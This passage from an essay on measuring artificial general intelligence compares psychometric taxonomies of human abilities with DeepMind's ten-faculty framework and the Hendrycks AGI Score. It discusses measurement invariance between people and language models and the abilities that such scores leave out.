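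Researchers can use psychometric network analysis to study test scores without assuming an underlying factor. It links each pair of tests by their partial correlation, the correlation that remains when all the other tests are held constant. In the invented four-test table, vocabulary and general information correlate at .64, and their partial correlation is still about .57. Vocabulary and shape grids correlate at .36, but their partial correlation is only about .09. The four tests still form two groups of two, although the analysis never calculates g.

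McGrew and colleagues applied this method to scores on the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery from people aged 9 to 19. Their results supported the main CHC broad abilities and suggested that working memory and control of attention may be central to the network. A further analysis suggested that learning and retrieval are separate aspects of long-term memory, which gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to make storage and retrieval separate domains.

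An AGI definition based on a network model could therefore keep much the same list of domains, but the total score would mean something different. McGrew and colleagues compare g in these theories to the horsepower of a car engine, which results from many parts working together and is not itself a part. If Horn was right, an AGI Score of 57% summarizes separate results and does not measure a single underlying quantity.

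### Other lists of human abilities

The best-tested rival to CHC theory divides abilities by the kind of material people work with. The British psychologist Philip Vernon placed two large groups of abilities below g, one verbal and educational, the other practical and spatial. Johnson and Bouchard (2005), in *The structure of human intelligence*, compared his model with the Cattell–Horn model and Carroll's, using the scores of 436 adults on 42 tests. Vernon's model fitted significantly better than the other two, meaning that the correlations it predicted between test scores were closer to the real ones. They then improved it by adding a memory factor and a separate factor for image rotation, the ability to turn a shape around in one's mind. They call the result the verbal, perceptual and image rotation (VPR) model.

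The VPR model has also done well on older data. In a second paper, Johnson and Bouchard (2005) found that it fitted better than Vernon's original model or the Cattell–Horn model on a battery of 60 tests that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1941. Major, Johnson and Deary (2012) found that it also fitted better than CHC theory and an extended Cattell–Horn model on tests taken by American high school students in 1960.

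These older data sets have an advantage over modern batteries because their tests predate CHC theory by decades and could not have been designed to match it. But Johnson co-wrote all three papers, so the VPR model still needs more support from researchers who did not help develop it. McGrew's comparison of three models doesn't settle the matter because it leaves out the VPR model.

The separate rotation factor affects how researchers interpret a total score. Johnson and Bouchard (2007) apply the model to differences between men and women. Earlier studies had found at most a very small difference in general ability, but men did better on visuospatial tasks and women on verbal usage and perceptual speed. Two groups can therefore have almost the same total score and still differ in the abilities that make it up.

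According to McGrew, Cattell's later taxonomy had four general capacities: fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed. He put vision, hearing and the other senses in a second group, and learned skills such as literacy and numeracy in a third. Crystallised intelligence belonged with the learned skills, but it was so broad that it behaved like a fifth general capacity. Under this taxonomy, reading, writing and mathematics, which account for 20 of GPT-5's 57 points, would not count as general capacities.

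The table below regroups GPT-5's published points under these lists and gives each category equal weight.

| List | GPT-5's result in each category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten CHC-derived domains | As published | 57% |
| Cattell's four general capacities | Reasoning 70%, memory 20%, retrieval fluency 67%, speed 30% | 47% |
| Cattell's four plus crystallised intelligence | As above, with knowledge 90% | 55% |
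| VPR model | Verbal 95%, perceptual 50%, image rotation 0% | 48% |

These figures are rough. "Memory" combines working memory with long-term storage, "verbal" combines general knowledge with reading and writing, and "perceptual" uses only the visual perception tests. GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning stands in for image rotation, although those tests cover more than rotation. A different grouping would produce different totals, but GPT-5 falls far short of full marks on every list here. The reasons for the shortfall vary more from list to list. Memory is GPT-5's worst result on Cattell's lists, but the three VPR categories don't include long-term memory, so GPT-5's inability to store anything new would not show up there.

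Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences is better known to the public than any of these models. Gardner, an American psychologist, proposed seven intelligences in 1983 and later added an eighth. The eight are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising plants, animals and other features of nature). His evidence included brain injuries that damage one ability and spare others, and prodigies who excel in only one field. He did not derive the intelligences from factor analysis.

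With equal weights, each of Gardner's eight intelligences would be worth 12.5% of the score. Musical ability would count for much more than it does in the AGI Score, where rhythm and musical judgement are worth two points together. Understanding other people would also count for more, since theory of mind is worth only two points there. The main obstacle is measurement, because an evaluator would have to invent tests of bodily skill and self-understanding for a machine, and Gardner's theory has no standard test battery to adapt.

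### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The main alternative in AI is Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026. Like the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it divides cognition into ten parts, but it draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind rather than factor analysis.

These methods can reveal abilities that factor analysis would miss. A patient who can still see edges and colours but no longer recognises objects gives researchers a reason to treat these as separate abilities, even if healthy people differ too little in either for factor analysis to detect it. DeepMind's list makes the same distinction within perception.

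The drawback is that researchers have no statistical test for deciding where to stop dividing cognition into faculties. The framework presents its list as a hypothesis and a starting point, and says that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled. The list has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the others together.

| DeepMind faculty | What it includes | Nearest part of the AGI Score |
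|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Writing, voice, moving a pointer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | No domain of its own |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and skills over time | General knowledge, long-term memory storage and retrieval |
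| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction and induction |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | No domain of its own |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking | Planning and adaptation, two points in total |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields | Much of mathematical ability |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Theory of mind, two points |
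| Not a faculty | Response speed | Speed, ten points |

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide cognition differently. General knowledge is a separate domain in the AGI Score, while DeepMind makes it part of memory. DeepMind avoids separating short-term from long-term memory because these are human brain mechanisms that an AI system may not have. It prefers to test how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long.

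The choice of taxonomy can change a system's score, as the treatment of processing speed shows. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats speed as only partly cognitive, because a system's response time also depends on its hardware and network connection. It recommends measuring speed across all ten of its faculties but doesn't make speed one of them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left speed out and weighted their other nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%.

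Image generation can earn three points in the AGI Score, but DeepMind's list omits it. DeepMind groups it with LiDAR, a way of sensing distance with laser light, as something AI systems can do and people can't, and leaves such abilities for future versions of the list.

The two approaches also treat tools differently. The AGI Score excludes external tools such as internet search. DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it. DeepMind acknowledges a drawback, which is that if a system can look up a historical event, a question about that event tests search rather than memory. It lets each test's designer decide on tool access, but wants people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

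DeepMind's evaluation has three steps. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions it could not have seen in training, and have an independent third party check the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

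The result is a cognitive profile with no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes three possible outcomes. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but the paper still calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

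Because the framework reports a profile without a total score, nobody has to decide whether attention is worth as much as reasoning, and a high score for one faculty can't hide a low score for another. But a profile doesn't always show which of two systems is ahead. If one system is at the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for memory, and the other has those scores reversed, the framework gives no basis for ranking either first.

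The weighting problem also arises within each faculty. To place a system on a single scale for memory, an evaluator has to combine its results on facts, events and skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that evaluators could simply aggregate the task results or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how difficult the questions are, but it doesn't choose between them. It asks evaluators to report their uncertainty, which can come from poor tasks, tests that measure the wrong thing, and systems that give different answers to the same question.

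DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises earlier AGI benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. But its own profiles are of hypothetical systems, and it acknowledges large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the paper, it also launched a competition on Kaggle, its data science platform, to build the missing tests.

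## Whether categories fitted to human differences apply to machines

Except for Gardner's intelligences and DeepMind's faculties, the taxonomies compared so far come from correlations between people's test scores, so their categories describe how people differ. An AGI definition uses the same categories as a list of abilities that a single system should have. This use would be straightforward if the factors that distinguish people were also the working parts of each person's mind, but factor analysis can't show that they are.

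### What a factor describes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 on an intelligence test. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, remembers how addition works and tries a few rules. Then he notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. A psychologist could describe each step without mentioning general intelligence. The concept becomes useful only for explaining why Einstein solved more problems than somebody else.

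The example works better against g than against the broad abilities, because working memory does appear as a step in the example. Psychologists also have evidence for working memory from decades of experiments that don't depend on factor analysis. But the CHC factor with the same name is a dimension on which people differ, and two people can have the same position on it for different reasons. In another of the paper's examples, John and Peter are equally intelligent and fail the same puzzle, John because he has trouble remembering series of patterns and Peter because he has trouble imagining rotating shapes.

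A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Someone wearing platform shoes can reach a high shelf just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody has shown this for intelligence. Assuming it anyway is a fallacy of division, which means taking something true of a group to be true of each member.

They also cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others, who gave simulated people different mental structures. One person's scores over time followed a single factor, another's followed two, and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted everyone's scores from a single moment very well, even though most of the simulated people had some other structure. Researchers therefore can't infer how any one member of a population works from a model that fits the population well. According to Borsboom and colleagues, psychologists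 can't yet say whether intelligence has the same structure within each person as it has between people.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, a later reply to a critic, Borsboom (2015) explains what a position on a factor means. If John's score on g is 1, then 84% of the population scores below him, and the model contains no other information about him. His score would fall to 0 if he became less able, or if everyone else became more able while he stayed the same. If everyone else died, he could still answer 40 questions correctly, but his position on g would no longer mean anything. Borsboom finds this purely comparative reading unsatisfying, since psychologists who look for genes for intelligence clearly have something inside the person in mind, but he argues that the statistics don't commit anyone to more than the comparison.

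CHC theory was derived from human test scores. A grader can count the Raven's puzzles GPT-5 solves and find the percentile of people with the same count, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but this only ranks its score among human scores. Ranking its fluid reasoning against people's also requires assuming that the puzzles measure the same thing in GPT-5 as in people.

Machines may still have a human-like structure. A network trained on human writing, for example, might develop something like separate stores for facts and for recent events. But the fact that the categories fit people well is not a reason to expect this in machines.

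### Measurement invariance

Psychologists check for measurement invariance between two groups, such as native and non-native speakers of a language, with a simple model of a test score:

x = a + bθ + e

Here x is the score, θ is the ability, b is the loading, a is the intercept (the expected score when θ is 0) and e is random error. Scores can be compared between two groups only if a and b are the same in both. Suppose that in people a is 50 and b is 10, with ability measured in standard deviations from the human average. The table shows what a score of 70 would mean for a machine under different assumptions.

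| | Intercept | Loading | Ability behind a score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Machines, same values | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Machines, higher intercept | 60 | 10 | 1 |
| Machines, lower loading | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Machines, no loading | 70 | 0 | Any value |

When only the intercepts differ between humans and machines, a ten-point gap between two machines still reflects the same difference in ability as a ten-point gap between two people. But an AGI definition compares a machine's level with a human level, so it also needs equal intercepts.

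Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a stricter definition, from the psychometrician William Meredith. It requires the whole distribution of scores at a given level of ability to be the same in every group:

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

In this formula, g stands for the group, not the general factor. The stricter version also rules out a test that is equally accurate on average in both groups but much noisier in one.

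Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers have to give several tests of the same ability to a sample from each group, estimate the intercepts and loadings, and check whether these differ between groups by more than chance. With machines, it isn't clear what to sample. A researcher can run one model many times and treat the runs as a population, or treat each model as an individual. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many are built from the same few base models. Researchers may also find the wrong factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that factors extracted from many models' results often stand in for model size.

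The difficulty also applies to comparisons between models. Training a model on thousands of legal questions can raise its score on a legal test without improving its general ability. Any lead over a rival model on that test would then partly reflect the training.

### Digit span and reaction time

In a digit span test, a psychologist reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults manage about seven. The person hears the list only once, so the score depends largely on how much he or she can hold in mind. People need the same limited store for other tasks, so a psychologist might reasonably expect somebody with a very short span to lose track of long spoken instructions.

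A language model given the digits as text can refer back to them before producing each one, because they stay in its input while it writes the answer. This is closer to copying digits from a sheet of paper than to recalling them. A psychologist would not record a digit span of 20 for someone who copied 20 digits, because copying shows that the person can read and write rather than how many digits they can remember.

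Nearly any recent model will get full marks on a short list, however well or badly it handles harder memory tasks. In the equation, the loading is then close to zero and the intercept is the maximum score, as in the last row of the table. Mistakes can also mean something different. Many models receive text in chunks that may contain several digits, so a model that garbles a list when reversing it may have trouble with the chunks rather than too little memory.

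Language models have their own memory limits. Their input has a maximum length, and they can overlook a detail in a long document. A test with much longer texts and more distracting material would measure these limits, though it would no longer be a digit span test. GPT-4 and GPT-5's full marks for textual working memory therefore don't show that either model has a memory store like a person's.

Reaction time fits machines poorly for a different reason. A person's reaction time depends on their eyes, nerves, brain and muscles, which they can't exchange for faster ones. A model's response time depends partly on its hardware and network connection, as DeepMind's researchers point out. If the human pass mark were half a second, the same model could fail by taking 0.9 seconds on a busy server and pass by taking 0.4 seconds on a dedicated one, while giving the same answers.

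A model's baseline response time depends partly on its hardware. GPT-5 failed seven of the ten speed tests. If slowness was the only reason, faster hardware could raise its total from 57% to 64% without changing its answers. This is a serious objection to treating speed as a property of the model's mind, but not to testing whether a product can keep up with a person, because a user has to wait for the whole system.

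### Studies of people and language models

The most direct tests of invariance use personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues looked at the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, it loaded .60 on the open-mindedness factor. In 100 runs of GPT-4, it loaded .25 on that factor and almost the same, .24, on neuroticism. Open-mindedness therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

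This result depends on treating repeated runs as a population, which Sühr and colleagues admit is open to dispute. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so they had to leave those out. But *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also gave models different personas and still found no invariance.

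*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers were consistent enough to pass a common statistical check for reliability, but the five personality factors did not appear, a problem the reliability check alone would have missed.

Personality questionnaires are weaker evidence about abilities, because they have no right answers and a model can agree with everything. Two studies of exams give stronger evidence. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) compared chatbots with people on a 22-question chemistry test and 20 mathematical questions from a university entrance exam. It used answers from 931 school students and more than 4,800 applicants, and 20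 runs each of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They measured how far each set of answers departed from the pattern in which a test-taker gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. On a test of five questions, ordered from easiest to hardest for people, a student who answers only the first three correctly fits the pattern perfectly. A chatbot that answers only the second, fourth and fifth correctly also scores three, but in five pairs of questions it gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The most such pairs possible with a score of three is six.

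Strugatski and Alexandron used four statistics of this kind. On all four, for both exams, each chatbot departed from the human pattern significantly more than people did. The chatbots also differed from one another on most of the measures. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty, because 20 runs of one model vary less than 20 students do, but the difference between chatbots and people was in the same direction in all 24 comparisons.

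*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) examines which questions caused the difference. A question shows differential item functioning if people and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test have different chances of getting it right. Looking for such questions is a way to check measurement invariance one question at a time. The study used the same chemistry test and 40 questions from the entrance exam, and pooled 120 runs from six chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

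Their main method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance questions. They later judged one of the flagged chemistry questions unreliable because it hardly correlated with the rest of the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to six of the others.

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration after several changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
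| Electron transfer in a reaction | 37% | 80% |
| Interpreting a diagram of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Calculating a mass from a gas volume | 83% | 46% |
| Comparing gas volumes under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

Students averaged about 71% on the 22 chemistry questions and chatbots about 76%, but the two groups struggled with different questions. Many chatbots failed questions that most students found easy, and nearly all of them correctly answered some questions that half the students got wrong.

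Zeinfeld and colleagues also reran the analysis 50 times with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. Their main method raised no false alarms on the entrance exam, so its results there are unlikely to be noise. A simpler method disagreed with it about many questions and raised false alarms more often. But the newer chatbots may have seen some of the questions in training, and the exams mix several abilities, so a flagged question might reflect a weakness with diagrams rather than a different kind of chemical knowledge.

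That last possibility is a problem for a domain score. Test designers can put diagrams in a chemistry test because most students can interpret them. For a chatbot, the same test may partly measure vision. Removing the diagrams can fix this, but the grader first has to notice the problem.

### The taxonomy as a checklist

Supporters of a taxonomy-based definition can reply that it doesn't require machine abilities to be structured like human ones. They can use CHC theory as a checklist of things people can do and test whether a system can do each one.

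Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, provide much of the argument for this reply. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- Generality is the idea that a system should perform well across a wide range of tasks.
- Stability is the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence.
- Realism is the idea that a real underlying property, intelligence, produces the success.

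Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators need only generality, which they formally define as a model's expected performance averaged over tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. Realism adds a hidden quantity that determines performance on every task, but they say this adds nothing an evaluator can observe. In their thought experiment, an engineer who doesn't believe in "athletic intelligence" can still build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo.

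They also point out that models with higher scores on ARC, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks, don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weaker support than the formal argument, because voters may reward tone and layout, so a model could reason better and still lose.

Their approach leaves open who chooses Q. A list drawn from CHC theory is one option, with the advantage that nobody designed it to favor a particular AI system. But using the same ten domains every time brings back some of the stability assumption, even if graders can replace the individual tests.

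Psychometricians' distinction between reflective and formative measures makes the checklist reply more precise. In a reflective measure, an underlying ability causes the test scores, as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer. In a formative measure, the scores make up the total, as rent, food and fuel prices make up a cost-of-living index, which can be calculated without finding a common cause of those prices. If the AGI Score is formative, GPT-5's 57% doesn't depend on the model having a general factor or sharing any factor loadings with people.

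The reply is strongest when the checklist entries are tasks, such as repeating a short list of digits, because a system meets such an entry just by doing the task. If an entry is an ability, such as human-level working memory, it has to be inferred from test scores, which again requires invariance.

If the framework is read as a checklist, its ten scores show how much of the list a system covers and where it falls short. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is an important gap whether or not the model has anything resembling a human memory store. A grader can also say that a system matches a well-educated adult on a particular task, provided both did it under comparable conditions.

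A test score doesn't show why a system earned it. GPT-5 received one of the four points for visual working memory, but it might have lost the other three because it perceived the images badly, failed to keep track of them or misunderstood the instructions. Even a close match with human behaviour would not establish the mechanism behind it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Other language models without that training predicted people's choices on a standard decision task about as well, using only a description of the task that they could look up. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level results.

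Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine. Unlike a checklist, this comparison assumes that the domains correspond to parts that depend on one another. That may be true of some domains, but the domain scores can't establish it. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing inside a model, or in its input, and see which abilities suffer. They can do this far more freely with a model than with a person.

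The checklist reply doesn't justify predictions about untested tasks either. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, so one score helps predict others. Researchers have to check separately whether this holds for machines. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared their scores with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlated negatively with it. Those tests concern attitudes, and ability scores may predict better.

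Dhar and colleagues argue mathematically that results on many tasks give a better guarantee about new tasks than results on a single task, provided the new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The AGI Score's tasks are not a random sample of office work, scientific research or anything else a system might do, so anyone who wants to use the domain scores to forecast performance on such work would have to show, across many models, that the scores predict it.

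## Abilities that human taxonomies leave out

A checklist gives no weight to abilities it doesn't list. Two systems with the same ten domain scores get the same AGI Score, even if only one can keep a project going for a month. An ability can be left off the list for four reasons: nearly everybody has it, nobody put it in a test battery, the people who wrote the AGI definition removed it, or humans don't have it.

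### Abilities that nearly everyone has

Factor analysis starts from correlations between test scores, and a test that everyone passes doesn't correlate with anything because its scores don't vary. Suppose five people take a vocabulary test and a test of counting small groups of objects, and all five answer every counting question correctly. Their vocabulary scores may differ, but their counting scores don't, so factor analysis can't identify counting as an ability from these results.

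| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Counting | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

To calculate the correlation between two tests, an analyst divides by the standard deviation of each. If everyone gets the same score on a counting test, its standard deviation is 0, so its correlation with any other test is undefined. The analyst has to drop the counting test, and the taxonomy then has no counting factor, even though people count small groups of things every day.

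AI models can differ widely on tasks where people score about the same. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models and eleven people a game in which players open boxes to find tokens and lose marks for reopening boxes that can't contain one. When the boxes appeared only as pictures, the models' scores ran from 0 to 1. People clustered near the top, with an average of about .96 on the easier version, though eleven is a small sample.

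In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Humanity's First Exam, a test of reliability with 544 prompts built from very simple tasks (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.6% on a stricter measure that requires a model to solve all four variants of a task across repeated attempts.

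Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. People also make mistakes when counting, and Rojas gives no human result for comparison. Visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the AGI Score already tests vision. The score mostly leaves out consistency, because its pass marks usually require a certain accuracy over many questions rather than getting the same simple thing right every time.

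### Untested, removed and non-human abilities

Psychologists can also miss an ability because it can't be measured with short tests given to one person at a time. Such tests can't show whether somebody will still be pursuing the same goal in six months or how well they would run a team.

Hendrycks and colleagues made other omissions deliberately, removing most of motor speed and all of four broad abilities: touch, smell, the sense of the body's position, and skilled movement. Restoring those four as equally weighted domains would lower GPT-5's total from 57% (5.7 out of 10) to 41% (5.7 out of 14) if it scored zero on each.

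Some machine abilities have no place in a human taxonomy because people lack them. A language model, for example, receives text directly as tokens, whereas people have to see or touch it. For this ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* requires an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

Running many coordinated copies of oneself is harder to compare with anything people do. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in four. If 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − .75²⁰, or 99.7%. This helps only if the copies don't all make the same mistakes and something can recognise the correct answer. A system that meets both conditions could be far more useful than you would expect from its score on a single attempt.

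No sample of individuals can provide a norm for dividing work among copies and combining the results, though a team of people might be a fair comparison for some tasks. The AGI Score has no test for this ability. DeepMind would test a whole system, including any built-in ability to call on other AI systems, so some of the benefit would appear in the system's scores for reasoning or problem solving.

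### DeepMind's call for new tests

DeepMind launched its Kaggle contest alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026 to find tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest ran until 16 April and offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

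Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won a prize for executive functions, according to one of its two makers in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In another entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), models draw up staff rotas. A third, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tests metacognition.

The contest produced candidate tests for the missing faculties. These can rank models, but most of the norming needed to compare models with people remains to be done. Five people tried the Turn Bench games, whereas DeepMind's own protocol calls for a large, demographically representative sample.

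The table shows how CHC theory and the AGI Score treat six abilities that a critic might want to add. The middle column refers to McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities.

| Ability | A CHC broad ability? | Place in the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | No | No test of its own; avoiding hallucination (4 points) is closest |
| Attention and executive control | No, though fluid reasoning and working memory involve control of attention | Planning (1 point), adaptation (1) |
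| Sustained pursuit of goals | No | None |
| Social cognition | No | Theory of mind (2 points) |
| Creativity | No, though retrieval fluency includes producing ideas | Part of retrieval fluency (6 points) |
| Physical skill | Yes, several | Moving a pointer (1 point) |

### Metacognition and executive control

The AGI Score tests a small part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, by checking whether a system hallucinates. To answer one sample question, about the strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, a system has to notice that there was no such campaign. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucination, so its total already reflects some of its weakness in metacognition.

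A fuller test would check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. Turn Bench points out that a model can report sensible percentages without acting on them, and suggests using bets instead. For example, a right answer might win one point, a wrong answer might lose three, and declining to answer might score zero. A model trying to maximise its expected score should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, so its choice shows whether its confidence is above 75%.

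Evidence from 2026 points to a weakness but doesn't measure it precisely. On *Prajna-Bench*, seven models scored between 0.30 and 0.58, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest. These scores use the benchmark's own scoring scheme and don't show how far the models fall short of people. The Turn Bench maker reports that newer models are better at checking a doubtful claim before building on it, though they often make the claim first.

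The AGI Score gives one point for planning, a part of executive control. GPT-5 earned that point, but a single point can't show how planning performance changes as a task grows. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, a program generates rota problems with 105 to 3,360 slots and compares each model's answer with the best possible rota. The average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 97.7 to 31.2. Most people would also struggle to fill thousands of slots by hand, so the drop shows that the models' planning ability is limited, but not that it is below the human level.

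The Turn Bench games are better evidence of a human advantage because all five human testers found the battle games trivial. In one of the other games, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model spent five days of game time on a farm it could no longer finish, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the games' maker concedes that nobody has shown a link between these games and real work.

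Haznitrama and colleagues found stronger performance than those games suggest. In their card-sorting test, the rule changes without warning. More models reached the human range on it than on the study's other two tests, and the best models matched or outperformed people when given the cards as text. GPT-5's zero for adaptation in the AGI Score also comes from a card-sorting test, so a grader should be cautious about concluding from it that language models can't adapt. When weaker models were given the cards as pictures, they made most of their mistakes after finding the right rule, because they stopped following it or returned to one that had already failed.

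### Long-term goals and social cognition

The AGI Score doesn't directly test persistence, which means sticking to a plan for weeks rather than just making one. The closest it comes is a memory task in which a system has to keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder. That task doesn't show whether the system would finish a long project, deal with setbacks or abandon a goal that no longer made sense.

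Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, named planning for long-term tasks as one of the remaining obstacles to AGI. He said this more than six months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and an executive's judgement is weaker evidence than a test.

Small error rates make long projects difficult. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has a less than 50% chance of finishing a 23-step project. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can complete much longer projects. Two systems with the same accuracy on short questions could therefore differ greatly in how long they can work alone, and the AGI Score would not show this difference.

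Social cognition includes interpreting faces and tones of voice, working out what other people think, cooperating and negotiating. The AGI Score's two points for theory of mind mainly cover working out what other people think. In a sample question, Mary picks up a can containing mouldy crisps, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. The score also includes recognising facial expressions, as part of visual perception, and holding a fluent conversation, as part of the voice test.

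GPT-5's full marks show that it can follow short stories about belief, but not how it would handle a negotiation in which the other side conceals its aims and changes its offer. Leaving out such skills could just as easily hide a strength, because some models may persuade or negotiate better than most people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes persuasion, negotiation and deception, but warns that persuasion and deception could be harmful. A definition based only on ability would still have to count both.

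### Creativity and physical skill

Researchers commonly call an idea creative if it is both new and good. DeepMind leaves creativity out of its ten faculties because judging whether an idea is good is subjective, and because creativity may be part of intelligent behaviour in general. The AGI Score tests a related skill by asking for as many uses of a pencil as possible, or for several ways to get a reluctant child to school. But someone can list 40 uses without thinking of an original one.

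*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, including brainstorming, stories, metaphors, humour and scientific ideas. It also compared models with people on five tasks. The best person beat the best model, though the leading models came close. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper generally found that leading models match or exceed the average person at producing varied ideas but fall short of the most creative people.

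The AGI definition's standard is a well-educated adult, and few well-educated adults are the most creative person in a study. By that standard, these results suggest that leaving creativity out may hide a strength of AI. Hassabis has a more demanding standard, which tasks such as listing uses for a pencil barely test. Observer reports that he expects AGI to coincide with "true creativity", including the ability to come up with the right scientific questions as well as answer them.

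Leaving out physical skill hides an obvious weakness in a system without a body. The AGI Score still has a few tests related to movement, including a question about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, which includes this question, and none for moving a pointer.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason for excluding movement, since a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. But their distinction between the mind and its actuators isn't clear-cut, because much of the work of catching a ball, which includes predicting its path and coordinating dozens of muscles, happens in the brain. DeepMind's list includes movement but leaves touch and smell for later because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

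### Combinations of listed abilities

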